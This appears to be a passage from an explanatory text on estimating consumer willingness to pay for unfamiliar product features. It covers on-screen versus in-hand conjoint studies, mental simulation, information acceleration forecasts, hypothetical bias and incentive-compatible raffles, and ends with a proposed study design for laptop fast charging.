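People preferred the large bag when they saw the bags on screen, but the small one when they had them in hand. A company that relied on the screen ratings would have made the wrong size, even though everyone was familiar with bags and the description gave the dimensions. Some of the other changes in dollar values arose because price had about a third less effect on ratings when people had the bags in front of them.

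Dzyabura and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that people learn things from a real bag, such as how much room the laptop sleeve takes up. The other is that a list of features draws attention to small ones, like a strap pad, that are easy to overlook on a real bag.

The group who handled the bags first helps to separate these explanations, because they kept what they had learned when they moved to the screen. They preferred the small size in both tasks, which suggests that the other group had misjudged size. But they still valued the bottle pocket at about $28 on screen and at nothing in hand. Experience seems to have taught them which size they preferred, as Plott would expect. The pocket's value still depended on whether they were viewing the bag on screen or handling it, which fits Slovic's explanation.

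The evidence is less clear for colour. An overall test found no significant difference between the two groups' in-hand ratings, but a colourful design lowered those ratings by 0.71 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. The difference between these two effects is about three times its standard error, so either the groups had different tastes or the order of the tasks affected even the in-hand ratings.

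#### Predicting what handling will change

The average value of size changed sign, but differences between people largely persisted. The published variances imply a correlation of 0.81 between a person's on-screen and in-hand part-worths for size. We can therefore use the formula that estimated Maria's value for a lighter laptop. Someone whose on-screen part-worth for a large bag was 0.67, one standard deviation above average, would have an expected in-hand part-worth of

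−0.31 + (0.18 / 0.16) × (0.67 − 0.27) = 0.14

Here −0.31 is the in-hand average, 0.27 is the on-screen average, 0.18 is the covariance and 0.16 is the on-screen variance. This person would probably still prefer the large bag, but only slightly.

Dzyabura and colleagues tested this kind of correction on 67 new people, who answered questions on screen and then chose from sets of four real bags. One version used hierarchical Bayes. The other averaged the in-hand part-worths of the 30 earlier respondents whose on-screen answers were most similar. The table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities each version assigned to the bags people chose.

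| Method | Average probability |
|---|---|
| On-screen answers alone | 19% |
| Guessing | 25% |
| Hierarchical Bayes correction | 26% |
| Similar respondents | 30% |

Each person's own on-screen answers predicted their choices worse than guessing, because they led to too many confident mistakes. The hierarchical Bayes correction predicted individual choices only slightly better than guessing, but it reduced the error in predicted market shares by about a third. Averaging similar respondents did not improve the market share predictions.

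The correction works only if some people have handled the feature. Dzyabura and colleagues say that it can't forecast demand for radical innovations that have no prototype. The direction of the error for bag size would also be a poor guide to its direction for fast charging, since handling made people value some features more and others less.

### Helping people imagine a product

An analyst without a prototype can ask people to imagine using the product, a technique researchers call mental simulation. Steve Hoeffler studied it in 2003 as an aid to measuring preferences for really new products (Feiereisen, 2008).

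What people imagine affects their answers. Zhao, Hoeffler and Zauberman (2011), in *Mental Simulation and Product Evaluation*, compared imagining the process of using a product with imagining the outcome. For fast charging, the process might be finding a socket and waiting ten minutes, and the outcome working through a long flight. Imagining the outcome raised evaluations more when people approached the task analytically, while imagining the process raised them more when they relied on their feelings. For products bought mainly for pleasure, both results reversed.

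An analyst could therefore raise the estimated value of fast charging just by changing the instructions. The experiments measured which instructions made people like a product more. That is useful for advertising, but an analyst making a forecast would need to know which instructions bring people's answers closest to what they say after using the product.

Analogies are another way to explain something unfamiliar. An advertisement could compare fast charging to filling a car with petrol. *Analogical learning of new product benefits* tested advertisements that compared a new product with something from a different domain. These analogies were related to better understanding for one of the two products tested, but had no significant direct relationship with preferences. People who understood the benefits better did tend to like the products more. An analogy that improves understanding without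 directly raising preferences may be useful for measurement, but it can also hide differences, such as the need to find a free socket in an airport before charging.

### Simulating a future market

The value of an electric car depends partly on things outside the car, such as charging stations and what other drivers say about it. In *Premarket Forecasting of Really New Products*, Urban, Weinberg and Hauser (1994) used a computer to try to show people the future market for such a car. They call this method information acceleration.

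In 1991, researchers invited Los Angeles drivers to consider the Apex, a two-seat electric car planned for 1995. The 284 people in the Apex group read invented newspaper articles about pollution and charging stations. They could then walk around a virtual showroom, question a salesperson, watch advertisements and hear actors playing other customers. They chose what to look at and for how long. They also drove an ordinary car converted to electric power.

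On average, people gave themselves a 53% chance of buying the Apex. To correct this figure, Urban and colleagues first compared it with each person's stated chances of buying the other cars they were considering, which reduced it to 24%. They also ran a similar simulation for the Toyota Celica, which was already on sale, and their model overestimated its sales by 10%.

The simulated future may have introduced another bias. People who saw it were 26% more likely to say they would buy an efficient petrol car than people who saw the same car in a 1991 setting. This could have been a realistic response to a world more concerned about pollution, or the articles could have led people to give the answer that seemed expected. The managers attributed half of the increase to each and multiplied all forecasts by 1 / (1 + 0.10 + 0.13) = 0.81. The multiplier would have been 0.74 if they had treated the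 whole increase as bias and 0.91 if they had treated none of it as bias. The forecast could therefore vary by almost a quarter depending on how they split the increase, which the experiment couldn't determine.

The company concluded that the Apex would not be profitable and delayed it, so there were no sales to compare with the forecast. Urban and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess whether the simulated future was valid.

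#### Checking the simulation

In one test from *Information Acceleration* (1995), Urban, Hauser and colleagues assigned 177 potential sports-car buyers to either a computer showroom or a real one with the same salesperson. People's stated chances of buying did not differ significantly between the two showrooms, but the margin of error was about 8 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

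Another test concerned a blood analyser for doctors' offices. Doctors became less likely to say they would buy it as they learned more, whether they consulted a simulated technician or their own technician. A survey that stopped after the first description would have overestimated demand.

The strongest test was a forecast for a camera with a new film format. The company made the forecast in 1992 and launched the camera in August 1993. The price was at least 30% higher than planned, and the advertising budget was 30% higher. In May 1994, *Consumer Reports* published a much less favourable review than the one in the simulation.

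| Forecast | Average monthly error up to May 1994 | Average monthly error after May 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 1992 | 27% | 106% |
| Adjusted for the actual marketing | 5% | 72% |
| Also adjusted for the review, using later sales | 5% | 11% |

Only the first row is a forecast the company could have used before the launch. The second row suggests that people's simulated reactions were a good guide to their purchases, but Urban and colleagues made its adjustments knowing which plans had changed. In the third row, they chose the size of the adjustment to match average sales after May 1994, so the 11% measures only how well the forecast followed monthly rises and falls in sales.

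People's answers can depend heavily on what the simulation contains. In a small survey of 42 people, those who read the real review were about a quarter as likely to say they would visit a shop as those who read the simulated one. Showing each group of respondents a different possible review would have given the company a range of forecasts before the launch.

### Answers that cost nothing

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a 2020 meta-analysis of 462 results from 87 studies, finds that people overstate their willingness to pay by a factor of two.

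Other reviews give different figures. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found a median ratio of 1.35 in 83 comparisons, while *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* found an average of 3.2 in 159. A few extreme results may explain part of the difference, since Murphy and colleagues report that the ratios were strongly skewed. For example, ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 2 and 10 have a median of 1.35 but an average of 3.1.

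If people say they would pay $60 for fast charging, dividing that amount by these three figures gives $30, $44 or $19. An average from other studies is therefore too imprecise for setting a price. The same bias can affect estimates that don't come from a direct question. The $40 prediction for fast charging came from a survey about 12 other features, and if people overstated what they would pay for all of those by a factor of two, the prediction should be $20.

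People may overstate the value of an unfamiliar attribute more than that of a familiar one, which could change how the attributes rank, whereas a uniform overstatement would not. Some indirect evidence comes from cheap talk, a short script that warns respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) describes a study of apples by Tonsor and Shupp in which the script worked better for people judging unfamiliar attributes.

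The script is not a reliable remedy. Xhakollari and colleagues examined 12 studies that tested it in choice experiments, and only three found it clearly effective. Some of the tests compared hypothetical answers with and without the script, which shows whether the script lowers WTP but not whether the lower figure is right. Moser and colleagues included real purchases and found that the script significantly lowered WTP for only one attribute and did not fully close the gap between hypothetical and real WTP.

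#### Making the answers count

A more direct approach is to give people a reason to answer truthfully. The bag study used a raffle based on a method that Min Ding published in 2007. The researchers told participants that the winner would receive a bag chosen to suit the preferences in the winner's answers, plus enough cash to bring the total value to $180. The cash meant people couldn't win a more valuable prize by pretending to like expensive bags.

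A laptop maker could do the same. Suppose fast charging adds $60 to the price, so the winner receives either a laptop with fast charging or the same laptop without it plus $60 in cash. Someone who values fast charging at $40 but claims to value it at $80 would get the feature and be $20 worse off than with the cash.

That incentive may be weak. With one prize for 500 respondents, the expected cost of the exaggeration is only 4 cents. The method also requires a product that the company can deliver. And it can't correct an honest mistake, since someone who has the wrong idea of what fast charging would be like will truthfully report the wrong value.

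### A procedure for an unfamiliar attribute

Each of these methods deals with a different source of error, so an analyst can combine them. For fast charging, a study could go as follows:

1. **Describe it.** Write a plain description and a more vivid one, include the drawbacks in both, and assign them to respondents at random. If the two descriptions give very different values, people probably don't have a settled view.
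2. **Let some people try it.** Lend prototypes to a random group for two weeks, so that they charge their laptops in the places where they normally work. If there is no prototype, simulate the product and its market as realistically as possible.
3. **Ask with something at stake.** Use a raffle, but leave it out for a random part of the group that only reads the descriptions. The difference between the two parts estimates how much people overstate when nothing is at stake.
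4. **Ask again later.** Question everyone at the start and again after the trial, including people who didn't receive a prototype. A further round a month or two later would show whether the effect of novelty wears off.
5. **Compare the answers.** Check whether the trial changed the average value, whether it brought the answers to the two descriptions closer together, and whether people's first answers predicted their later ones.

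The group without prototypes matters because repeating a survey can itself change people's answers, as in Hess's study of rail travellers. Suppose willingness to pay for fast charging falls from $60 to $38 among people who try it and from $60 to $52 among those who don't. The trial then accounts for only $14 of the $22 fall.

Trials are expensive, so it can make sense to combine a small one with a large online survey. Dzyabura and colleagues obtained quotes of $100 to $150 for each person who handles products in a supervised session, compared with $2 to $3 for each online respondent. They calculated that, for a fixed budget, combining the two reduced the variance of one in-hand part-worth by 28% compared with spending everything on in-person sessions, but the gain was much smaller for most features.

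The analyst can also compare the value people report after the trial with the $40 predicted from the 12 other features. This is a harder test than hiding one of the 12, because fast charging really was missing from the original survey. The company should record the prediction before the trial starts, as Pathak and Shi did before Boston's school reform.
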